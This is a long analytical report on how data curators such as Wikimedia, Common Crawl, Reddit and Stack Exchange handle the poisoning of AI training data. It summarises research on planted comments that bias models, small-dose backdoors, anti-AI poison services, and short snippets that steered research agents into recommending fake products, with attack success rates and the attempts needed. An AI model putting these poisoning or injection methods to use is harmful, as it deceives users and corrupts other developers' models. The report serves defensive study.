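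Neither announcement mentions poisoning. "Clean" here means free of formatting codes, so a vandal's sentence can be clean too. The Hugging Face announcement lists the revert-risk score among the data fields but doesn't suggest that developers use it to filter training text. It does say that a snapshot is usually fine for pretraining, but that advice is about outdated information, not vandalism.

Both releases are nonetheless a change from the position Johnson and colleagues described in 2024. Wikimedia now spends money preparing text specifically for people who train models. It has chosen to save them work on formatting but has left the screening to them. One likely reason is that customers notice formatting at once and often ask for it, whereas a successful poisoning attack could go unnoticed for years.

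With almost no effort, Wikimedia could add a few sentences to its announcements that explain what the revert-risk score means, recommend a threshold and advise developers to check high-risk articles again before training. It could also provide the plain article text with the riskiest recent edits already replaced by earlier versions, which would protect people who do not want to design a filter.

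### Tools for readers and editors

Wikimedia already spends money finding bad edits because vandalism harms readers and wastes volunteers' time. Johnson and colleagues describe a project that trained language models to predict reverts in 47 languages. Meehan told The Signpost that AI could help editors identify vandalism and reduce repetitive work that may contribute to burnout.

In spring 2026, Wikimedia's researchers planned a more basic improvement, a repeatable way to build ground-truth datasets, which are sets of examples that people have carefully labelled, in this case as vandalism or not. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE4.12.1 Establish a repeatable framework for establishing a "ground truth"* (2026) explains that staff kept struggling to judge automated detectors because they had no datasets built for the purpose. Without one, an engineer can count how often a detector agrees with past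 reverts, but editors sometimes revert good edits and miss bad ones.

The team planned to write general instructions for building such datasets and then build one for vandalism on English Wikipedia. They gave the task high priority and a deadline of 30 April. Staff later decided that it belonged to a different group, and one of them commented that it would probably need rewriting. Wikimedia may have done related work elsewhere, but if even a high-priority project for its own editors can run into such uncertainty, a project for outside developers would probably have to compete hard for the same people.

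They also have to respond to security emergencies. On 5 March 2026, an employee reviewing user-written code accidentally ran a malicious script from a volunteer's page. The script spread through accounts with special permissions and vandalised pages on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate. Administrators stopped all editing on Wikimedia's sites for about an hour. According to The Signpost, the clean-up did not erase any legitimate edits. The Product Safety and Integrity team, whose head reassured volunteers during the incident, also works on detecting abusive content.

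Better vandalism detection protects training data as a by-product if volunteers remove a bad edit before Wikimedia exports the page. If the export has already captured the edit, detection helps only if a developer uses the vandalism scores or later reverts to filter the text. It does not help if the edit looks legitimate enough to survive.

There is also a less obvious difference between protecting readers and protecting models. The number of readers who see a bad edit is roughly

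v × t

where v is the number of views per hour and t the number of hours the edit stays up. For a monthly export that copies the page at an unpredictable moment, the chance of including an edit that lasts less than a month is roughly

t / 720

because a month has about 720 hours. The number of views does not matter.

Suppose a popular article gets 1,000 views an hour and volunteers remove a false sentence after six minutes. About 100 people will have seen it, and the chance that the next export contains it is about 0.014%. If an obscure article gets one view a day and a false sentence stays up for ten days, ten people will have seen it, but the chance that the next export contains it is about 33%, some 2,400 times higher. Someone responsible for readers would therefore reasonably watch the popular article first, even though the obscure one is the greater worry for training data.

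This matters when Wikimedia decides how to measure its detectors. A tool that halved the time popular pages spent vandalised would clearly help readers but might hardly affect the exports. A dataset of labelled vandalism could serve both purposes if it included plenty of edits to little-read pages, and if engineers also counted how many bad versions an export copied. The 2026 task asks for guidance on which edits to sample, but its stated purpose is to support automatic detection of abusive content, and it does not mention exports.

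### Should readers' donations protect developers?

Wikimedia is a charity funded by its readers, and it has good reasons not to spend their donations on AI companies' security. People donate so that they and others can read Wikipedia. AI developers already take the text for free and can add to the cost of serving it, and some of their products keep readers away. Developers also know how they will use the text, so they can judge better than Wikimedia how much protection they need. If Wikimedia paid to screen their training data, it would cover an ordinary business expense for profitable companies.

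One stated purpose of Wikimedia Enterprise is to make large companies pay for their own heavy use, so that donations do not subsidise them. The companies can afford it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing records of its agents' activity. At that rate, 17 days of review would cost more than Enterprise earned in all of 2024–25.

Donors are also watching how Wikimedia spends its money. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an appeal to British readers in December 2026 set off complaints on social media about the Foundation's finances. The Foundation answered that infrastructure, security and automated traffic required continuing support. The reported $328 million in reserves suggests that Wikimedia could afford a modest fix, but whether it should pay for one is a separate question.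 Wikimedia would find it hard to defend asking readers for donations to help protect commercial chatbots.

The opposite case rests on the people who use those chatbots, many of whom are looking for the knowledge that Wikipedia exists to provide. Some used to read it directly. If a model repeats a vandal's sentence months after volunteers removed it, those people receive something that Wikipedia's own community had rejected. Meehan has said that when other platforms use the content, the human judgment behind it must be respected. An export that includes an edit but misses its revert a few minutes later falls short of that standard, whoever downloads it.

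Poisoned models could also harm Wikipedia. Editors may use them to summarise sources, translate articles or look for vandalism, and a biased model could introduce errors that volunteers then have to find. Wikipedia's reputation might suffer too, particularly because Wikimedia wants AI products to credit it more often. A chatbot that cited Wikipedia for a false claim would make it look unreliable, even if the live article were correct.

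These harms to Wikimedia are possible but probably small at present. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a poisoned export damaged a commercial model. A backdoor from Wikipedia's text would be hard to trace, so Wikipedia might never be blamed for it. Concern for its reputation gives Wikimedia more reason to prevent simple false statements than hidden behaviours, although these could do more damage to a developer.

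A fix that takes little staff time is easier to justify, because developers are not the only people who use the exports. Someone who reads Wikipedia offline, perhaps because of a poor internet connection, sees whatever the export contains and may keep the same copy for months. Donors have as much reason to support that person as any other Wikipedia reader. Wikimedia could reasonably hold recent edits back from the exports for a day for offline readers alone, if the change took little staff time.

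Wikimedia would need a better plan for funding an expensive fix. The earlier hypothetical fix, at $200,000 a year, would use about 5% of Enterprise's 2024–25 profit, but that profit already supports Wikimedia's projects, so readers would still lose something. If Wikimedia instead passed the cost on to Enterprise's customers, their payments would have to rise by about 2.4%. Some customers might object to paying for their competitors' protection, since everyone else could use the safer export for free. Still, the increase would be small compared with the 148% growth in Enterprise's revenue in a single year.

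## Common Crawl and comments on other people's websites

Wikimedia could export an earlier version of a page if the latest looked suspicious. Common Crawl can't, because it has no editors to revert a misleading comment under a blog post and no trusted version to restore. Yet it supplies nearly all the documents in open corpora such as Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb. It expects developers to remove harmful text, but they designed their filters mostly to catch other problems.

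### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search companies collected. Common Crawl says its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages.

A program chooses nearly all of them. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, describes the method. In 2023, the program selected pages from a database of about 25 billion addresses. It ranked websites by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a crawler can reach a site by following links:

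C(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, and a site two links away adds ½. The crawl includes more pages from sites with higher scores. About half of each crawl consists of addresses that earlier crawls had visited.

The score depends on links, so a site that publishes falsehoods can score well. DFRLab found 37 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. It thinks the site's score had probably risen.

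Baack reviewed 47 text models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. The archive supplied over 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

### Who pays for the crawl

Common Crawl's founder, Elbaz, paid for most of its work. *Financing Common Crawl* puts his contributions at about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, compared with $155,000 from Microsoft. AI companies became important donors in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

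Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, describes such donations in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". This does not fit the 2023 accounts. Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings, lists revenue of $1,297,813 and expenses of $600,149 for that year, so the two gifts made up 39% of Common Crawl's income and would have covered 83% of its expenses. Skrenta may have been thinking of later years, or of help that does not appear as spending. Amazon sponsors the dataset through its open data programme, according to IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation*, and Skrenta has put the cost of running Common Crawl at "millions of dollars".

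Nearly all of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that built Dolma 3, gave Common Crawl only $25,000 in 2023, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*.

Skrenta says that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. This protects its independence, but it also means a developer cannot buy a cleaner crawl, so P in the decision inequality is zero by policy. Common Crawl also has little money of its own for a fix. Grantable puts its 2024 revenue at about $1.5 million. The hypothetical $200,000 fix from the first section would take 13% of that, compared with about 0.1% of Wikimedia's.

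### From a comment to a training corpus

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment on someone else's website is to end up in training data. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. In their saved copies, they replaced the comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real sites. They then processed the copies with the tools that Ai2 used for Dolma 3.

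| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let 5.5% of pages through, so the whole calculation is

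3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead and does not explain the difference.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach a corpus, while 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. The 0.13% figure is also based on the assumption that an attacker tries every page on the web, and a long page counts as poisoned if it contains one short comment.

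A more useful figure is the number of attempts an attacker would need. To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that sufficed for a gibberish backdoor in the Souly experiments, an attacker would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools.

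The true number could be much higher. A visible comment section may require an account, or a spam filter may reject the post, and a saved page does not show either. The calculation also assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears. But several crawls have a chance to copy a comment that stays up for years.

Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the Souly experiments, which averaged about 1,700 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Nobody has tested whether that little text would be enough to poison a model.

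### What the planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the chosen company a higher probability than the same statement with the company names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoned text added to this rate, before and after clean post-training.

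| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the poison clearly worked on models of every size. Afterwards, the effect on the two largest models was only one to three points, which could be chance with 20 test questions for each pair of companies. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the effect on the largest model disappeared after post-training.

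Even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, was large for one attacker. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, it came to about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At the estimated success rate, an attacker would have to try about eight million pages to plant that many. For the smallest model, the same percentage was only about 500 comments, which still shifted its preferences by three points before post-training.

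Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a further test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against crude sabotage, but less against a campaign to promote a company.

### Channels that happen to be closed

Automated advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach training data. The page's code contains only an empty slot, which a script fills when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it saves the empty slot. Even when the researchers used a crawler that did run scripts, the extracted text lacked the main content of the advertisements.

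DFRLab noticed the same effect with Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names. Its sites load their articles by script, and the pages DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts. One, promoting a Chinese state television documentary, was evidently in the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1, because the model could reproduce it almost word for word.

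Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it avoids much of the advertisers' and propagandists' text at no extra cost, although nobody designed this as a defence against poisoning. It also misses honest sites that use scripts to load their text. If it began running scripts to capture those sites, it could let in some of the advertisers' and propagandists' text too.

### What site owners could do

Website owners can require commenters to register, limit how often they post, or review comments before publishing them. Unlike most measures against poisoning, these benefit the owner directly, because readers dislike spam. They also take time and put off some honest commenters. The incentive is weakest on an abandoned blog, which has few readers to protect but may still accept comments.

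The makers of website software could make changes for many website owners at once. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments. If a new default setting closed all those pages to automated posting, an attacker's chance of success on each page would fall from 0.13% to about 0.02%, and the attacker would have to try about 1.3 million pages to plant 250 documents. In practice, some owners would change the setting back or never install the update.

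Site owners can also block Common Crawl's crawler, which obeys robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. But the owners who block crawlers may be the ones who look after their sites best. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

Some sites disappear from the crawl by accident. Burns (2025) gives the example of Children's Hospital Los Angeles in *From SEO to AIO*, a post that Common Crawl has since marked as obsolete. The company that delivers the hospital's web pages blocked AI crawlers by default, apparently without the hospital realising. Such blocking removes reliable medical information from the crawl while leaving poorly maintained comment sections in it.

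### Common Crawl's position on harmful pages

Common Crawl's director told Baack that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should remove pages "at the point of use", not from the crawl. The main argument for this is that users have different needs. A researcher measuring hate speech, for example, needs an archive that contains it. Google searched Common Crawl for instructions that people had planted on websites to mislead web-browsing AI systems, which it could not have done if someone had already removed them.

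Common Crawl staff told Baack that spam was the only problem that made them intervene by hand during a crawl, because a network of linked spam pages can trap the crawler and fill the archive with junk. This fits the decision inequality, since Common Crawl itself loses money when its crawler is trapped, whereas poisoned text harms others.

Legal pressure also influences Common Crawl, as it did LAION. Common Crawl publishes a registry of every legal opt-out request it has received from publishers, and Skrenta says it filters the affected addresses from later crawls. It does not edit old archive files, because that would break their integrity. PPC Land reports The Atlantic's finding that no content file seemed to have changed since 2016. A poisoned page would therefore remain in the old files, and developers often combine crawls from several years.

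Common Crawl has said little in public about poisoning. No post on its blog between August 2025 and November 2026 mentions it in the title. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists Common Crawl's priorities as better coverage of neglected languages, openness and support for research. Staff may have dealt with poisoning privately, but no filter for it is publicly known.

Common Crawl has also studied a related problem, instructions planted in the llms.txt files that websites provide for AI systems to read. *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. A search for the most serious kind of planted instruction flagged ten files, but only four actually contained one. All four seemed to be jokes, experiments or attempts to make a point. Common Crawl published the results and the files so that others could study them, consistent with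 its preference for leaving filtering to users.

Common Crawl, meanwhile, encourages companies to get their pages into training data. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presents a free guide for marketers on staying "visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. Common Crawl has a legitimate interest in persuading sites to admit its crawler. But a company that publishes accurate pages about itself has a similar goal to one that plants praise in other people's comment sections, and the link-based score does not account for their motives.

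Common Crawl could help without removing anything. It already distributes labels from IBM that rate the quality of pages and sort them by topic. It could similarly label the parts of a page that visitors wrote. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging pages where new comments have appeared. Common Crawl already has those copies for pages it has visited more than once. As with LAION's checksums, the labels would protect only developers who used them.

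### What developers filter out

Developers could close the channel more completely than site owners or Common Crawl could. If a developer deleted every comment before extracting a page's text, the second step in the calculation would fall almost to zero, whatever the others did. The developer would also keep much of the benefit, because its own model would be safer. It would lose some useful text, such as readers' corrections and practical advice, and nobody has measured how much worse its models would be. Graf and colleagues suggest a milder option, keeping comments but filtering them more strictly.

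Nothing in the Dolma 3 process that Graf and colleagues tested does this. Its filters judge whole pages and look for repetition, odd symbols, the wrong language or poor writing. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. Noah Smith, one of the paper's authors, is affiliated with Ai2, so the institute presumably knows about the weakness. It is not publicly known whether the institute has since changed its filters. The largest AI companies do not publish enough about their data for outsiders to check whether they look for poison.

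Baack found that most developers used a version of Common Crawl that someone else had filtered, such as Google's C4, and that the makers of these versions did not update them in response to criticism. Filtering at the "point of use" therefore often falls to another curator, who has already published the data and may have little reason to keep working on it. Whoever builds the next large open corpus could protect many developers by treating comments separately from the start.

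### Publishers who want to damage models

Some site owners want the text that crawlers take from them to damage AI models. Artists and writers object that AI companies use their work without consent, imitate their style and threaten their jobs. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. Appeals to prevent this damage will not persuade publishers who intend it.

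The best-known project is Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for websites to give to AI crawlers. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026 and cited an anonymous source who told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

The movement may be smaller than its publicity suggests. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 25 Reddit communities and found that data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the actions against AI discussed in the groups most involved in the dispute. Altering pictures to protect them from AI was much more common. Poison Fountain's developer had written more than half of the posts in the service's own forum.

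The researchers checked 322 samples of its material by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them, such as an invented fact or code that does the wrong thing. The filters used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. C4's filters kept about half of the text and DCLM's almost none, but they rejected pages for their form rather than their errors. Six language models tested as fact-checkers agreed with the human reviewers much less than the reviewers agreed with one another. Stronger models might do better, but running them over billions of pages would be expensive.

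Very little of this material seems to reach the crawl. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that people on Reddit had identified as running such tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a program that generates endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time. The researchers found another 4,353 documents on sites run by the developer of a similar program. The total is fewer than 5,000 documents, compared with about 12.8 billion pages in Common Crawl's crawls for those six months. Other websites may pass on Poison Fountain's output without announcing it, so the true number could be higher. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb and found one page of Nepenthes text.

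They did not train a model on any of it, so there is no direct evidence that Poison Fountain works. It probably does little at this scale. Its errors have no trigger and differ from one response to the next, so they are more like the general corruption that Halder and colleagues studied than like a backdoor. The damage from such corruption depends on the share of the data that is bad, and that share is tiny here.

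Repeating a single message may be more effective. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered out those pages, or the model may have seen each one too rarely to memorise it.

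The evidence is stronger for images, but still mixed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites research showing that fewer than 100 images altered with the tool Nightshade can corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL responds to a particular prompt. It also cites later work in which such protections weakened once developers adapted their training or processed the images first, for example by enlarging them.

If text poisoning became more effective, other developers might be affected more than the largest AI companies, which can collect their own data and pay people to check it. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release their models openly to be more exposed, because they rely more on public crawls and often filter them less carefully. Graf and colleagues add that groups working in languages with little text online are especially vulnerable, since the same number of planted pages makes up a larger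 share of their training data.

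## Reddit and Stack Exchange, which license their archives

Common Crawl gives its archive away, so no developer can pay it for cleaner data. Reddit and the company behind Stack Exchange sell licences to AI companies, so they are a useful test of whether payment gives a curator a reason to keep poison out. Reddit hosts discussion forums, called subreddits, that volunteers moderate. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known being Stack Overflow, for programmers. Both companies have tightened control over who may copy their archives, but there is much less evidence that licence income has made them check the contents more carefully.

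### What the licences bring in

In January 2024, Reddit signed licences worth $203 million in total over several years, according to Fortune (2024). Its customers include Google and OpenAI, which train models on the posts and can show Reddit content in search results and ChatGPT's answers. Google pays about $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*.

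The table shows Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which PPC Land describes as mainly data licensing. The annual figures come from Reddit's filing for 2025 (Reddit, 2026). The 2026 figures are total revenue minus advertising revenue. The second-quarter amounts come from EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, and the third-quarter amounts come from EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) and Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026).

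| Period | Total revenue | Not from advertising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $804 million | $15 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $1,300 million | $115 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $2,203 million | $140 million | 6.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $805 million | $43 million | 5.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $895 million | $48 million | 5.4% |

Reddit's licensing revenue jumped in 2024 but has since grown more slowly than its advertising revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, other revenue, which includes licensing, rose 8%, while advertising revenue rose 75%. Other revenue is now only a slightly higher share of Reddit's total revenue than the 4% Wikimedia earned from its paid service in 2024–25.

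At the end of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from its existing long-term contracts, mostly content licences, but only $24.8 million of that in 2027. It therefore needs renewals or new customers to keep this income, which would give a buyer worried about planted posts a good opportunity to demand better screening.

The dispute that became public in 2026 was about traffic instead. Google's AI features use Reddit's discussions to answer people's questions, so fewer people visit Reddit. In July, Insider Monkey reported that Reddit might give up Google's money to stop this. That month, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quoted chief executive Steve Huffman as saying that people want Reddit itself, not a summary of it.

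Less is known about Stack Overflow's income from AI. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 without disclosing the price. When some users tried to delete their old contributions in protest, the company suspended their accounts, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. The company cited its terms, which give it a permanent license to every contribution. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. The company thus acted quickly against users who threatened the completeness of its archive, though they were removing honest answers rather than adding false ones.

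### How Reddit deals with planted posts

Marketers now try to influence chatbots through Reddit. In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies that were planting posts for AI systems to pick up. Members could still discuss these subjects in weekly threads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026).

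A moderator described one suspected case to 404 Media. Someone who appeared to be an ordinary patient posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After others had commented, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were responsible and had used bots to write some of the comments. The original post contained no obvious advertising, so a filter that checked posts only on arrival could easily have missed it.

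Volunteer moderators made this fix, the ban, without pay, although Reddit collects the licence fees. The ban also stopped honest members from starting discussions on a popular subject.

Reddit also fights manipulation at its own expense. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had been removing fake accounts and manipulated content for 20 years, and that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human was behind them. According to StatementDog's *Reddit Inc (RDDT) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of an earnings call, managers accepted that posts written with AI could be useful but wanted them labelled. They rejected fully automated accounts because Reddit exists for conversations between people.

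That reason concerns Reddit's users, not the companies that license their posts. Investors have at least raised data licensing and bots together. In notes by Dolphin Research, one questioner asked how Google and OpenAI were using the data, then asked about bots and whether verification could bring in revenue. The questioner described verification as something Reddit might sell, not as a way to protect the data it already sells.

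The licence contracts might contain promises about data quality. The revenue note in Reddit's filing gives the amounts still due and their timing but no quality terms, which an accounting note would not be expected to include. A clause that let a buyer pay less for a feed full of fake accounts would be strong evidence that licensing gives Reddit a financial reason to keep its data clean. Without such a clause, Reddit's efforts against bots are weak evidence of this, because they began long before it sold licences.

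### Stack Exchange's changes to its export

In 2023, Stack Exchange stopped publishing its export through the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. According to DevClass, technology chief Jody Bailey said the aim was to protect the data from "being misused by companies building LLMs", or large language models. Volunteer moderators, who were already on strike, added the export's return to their demands. According to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, the company resumed the export on 14 June 2023.

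On 12 July 2024, Stack Exchange announced that it would move its data export to its own website. To download the file, people now have to log in, open their settings page and agree that it is for their own use and for projects that do not include training a large language model. If they pass it on for that purpose, the company may refuse them future downloads.

The first reason given in the announcement, quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), was to put "commercial pressure" on the makers of language models to join the company's existing partners and give something back to contributors. The second was to make downloads quicker.

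Contributors objected on legal grounds as well as on principle. They had published their answers under CC BY-SA 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share their version on the same terms. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports a user's argument that this licence forbids additional restrictions. The company could reply that it was only setting conditions for using its download service, since the only penalty it threatens is losing future downloads.

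Some contributors responded by distributing the export themselves. *Save the data dump*, a campaign post on one of the network's sites, was an appeal to share copies through torrents, which spread a file across many computers. By the end of 2025, volunteers were still uploading unofficial copies to the Internet Archive. One of these, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), is 91.6 gigabytes.

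These copies make it harder to know who is responsible for the file. A developer who wants to train a model without buying a licence will probably choose the unofficial copy, and must trust that the volunteers haven't altered it. Official checksums could show whether they had, but the uploader alleges that the company changed its checksums without notice after publishing them, and recommends a list maintained by volunteers. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as replacing a faulty file, but developers still can't rely on checksums that change without notice.

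The company has also described some of its restrictions as security measures. Stack Overflow (2024) accused businesses without a licence of posing as cloud providers to "hack into community sites", and hoped its restrictions would turn "potential violators into trusted customers". Stack Exchange later denied that further limits on crawlers were meant to help sales, and cited the misuse of content for training AI.

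Unauthorised copying can be a security problem, but a different one from poisoning. None of these changes would remove a false answer from the export or hold back a recent edit. The company controls the website, the edit histories and the export, so, like Wikimedia, it could have added a review period when it moved the file. Instead, it changed who could download the file and for what purpose, which suggests it mainly wanted to control commercial use.

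### What 13 words did to research agents

The best measurements of planted text on these sites concern AI systems that read pages while answering a question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the experiments on research agents mentioned earlier in connection with Wikipedia. Research agents run many web searches on a question and write a report with sources. The three Cornell Tech researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants in Austin. All three agents used Google's search results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

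When the agents first ran normally, between 17% and 23% of the pages they found came from sites where users write the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied under 9%, so the study is mostly about Reddit. The agents kept finding the same pages when the researchers reworded a question, and one YouTube video appeared for all 11 versions of a question comparing vacuum cleaners. An attacker would therefore not need to guess a user's exact words.

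The researchers then put a program between each agent and its search results. Whenever the chosen page came up, the program added about 13 words praising a nonexistent product or business to the page's search snippet, the short extract shown under a link. If the page did not come up, the program left the results unchanged. Nobody posted anything on a real site. The table gives the results when the program altered one page per topic.

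| Agent | Runs in which the altered page came up | All reports that named the fake item | Reports that named it when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The middle column is a better guide to an attacker's overall chances than the last column, because the attacker cannot force the page to come up. The paper's summary emphasises the last column, 38% to 51%. Altering three pages per topic raised the middle column's figure to between 33% and 46%.

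Success also depended on the subject. When the altered page came up in the search results, every STORM report on alternatives to a roadside assistance service named the fake company, but none of its reports on cryptocurrencies named the fake coin. No altered page came up for weight-loss supplements, probably because health websites dominated the results. After moderators reported real manipulation, the researchers tested Co-STORM on 460 more specialised questions adapted from supplement forums, and it recommended a non-existent compound in 46 reports (10%).

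This setup favours the attacker because the program placed the words directly in the search snippet. A real attacker can post a comment but cannot choose which words Google displays. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. When the program altered three threads per topic, the fake item appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents read.

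Reddit blocks the agents' requests for full pages, so they normally get only snippets. The block did not protect them from planted text, and it may have helped the attacker, because 13 words are half of a typical snippet but would be about 1% of a typical thread. The researchers did not test such a short addition in full threads, so the idea that the block helped is a guess.

The researchers also did not test how long planted comments would survive moderation, and they chose topics where manipulation was likely to be profitable. They could not attack commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they only counted those agents' sources. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-written content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent. The reason for the gap is unknown, but it shows that an AI company may be able to avoid most of this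 exposure without Reddit's help.

When Co-STORM ignored all sites with user-written content, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand advice. Filtering for odd language failed because the planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter that rejected awkward writing would have removed genuine comments and kept the advertisement. The researchers estimated that having a language model check every user-written snippet would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not measure how many planted snippets the check would catch.

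### Why live pages give the host more reason to act

Text planted on a page misleads an agent only until a moderator deletes it and the search engine updates its index. A model trained on the page may keep what it learned for as long as anyone uses it, even if the text is later deleted. But one page can be enough to mislead an agent, while even the simple gibberish backdoor in the Souly experiments took 250 documents.

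The source is also much easier to find. In the main experiment with one altered page, the agents cited that page in 60% to 100% of the runs in which it came up. A user who doubts a recommendation can follow the link, find the comment and report it. If a trained model recommends the same product, nobody can tell from its answer which of billions of documents was responsible.

Someone still has to become suspicious, and the poisoned reports closely resembled those the same agents wrote without the planted text, because usually everything except one recommendation was sound. A citation also leads only to a page and an account name, not to the company that paid for the comment.

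Even so, this kind of manipulation has left a public record within weeks. The moderators of r/biohackers noticed the posts and changed their rules, and the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's view. Still, no comparable public record exists for a commercial model poisoned through a Wikipedia export.

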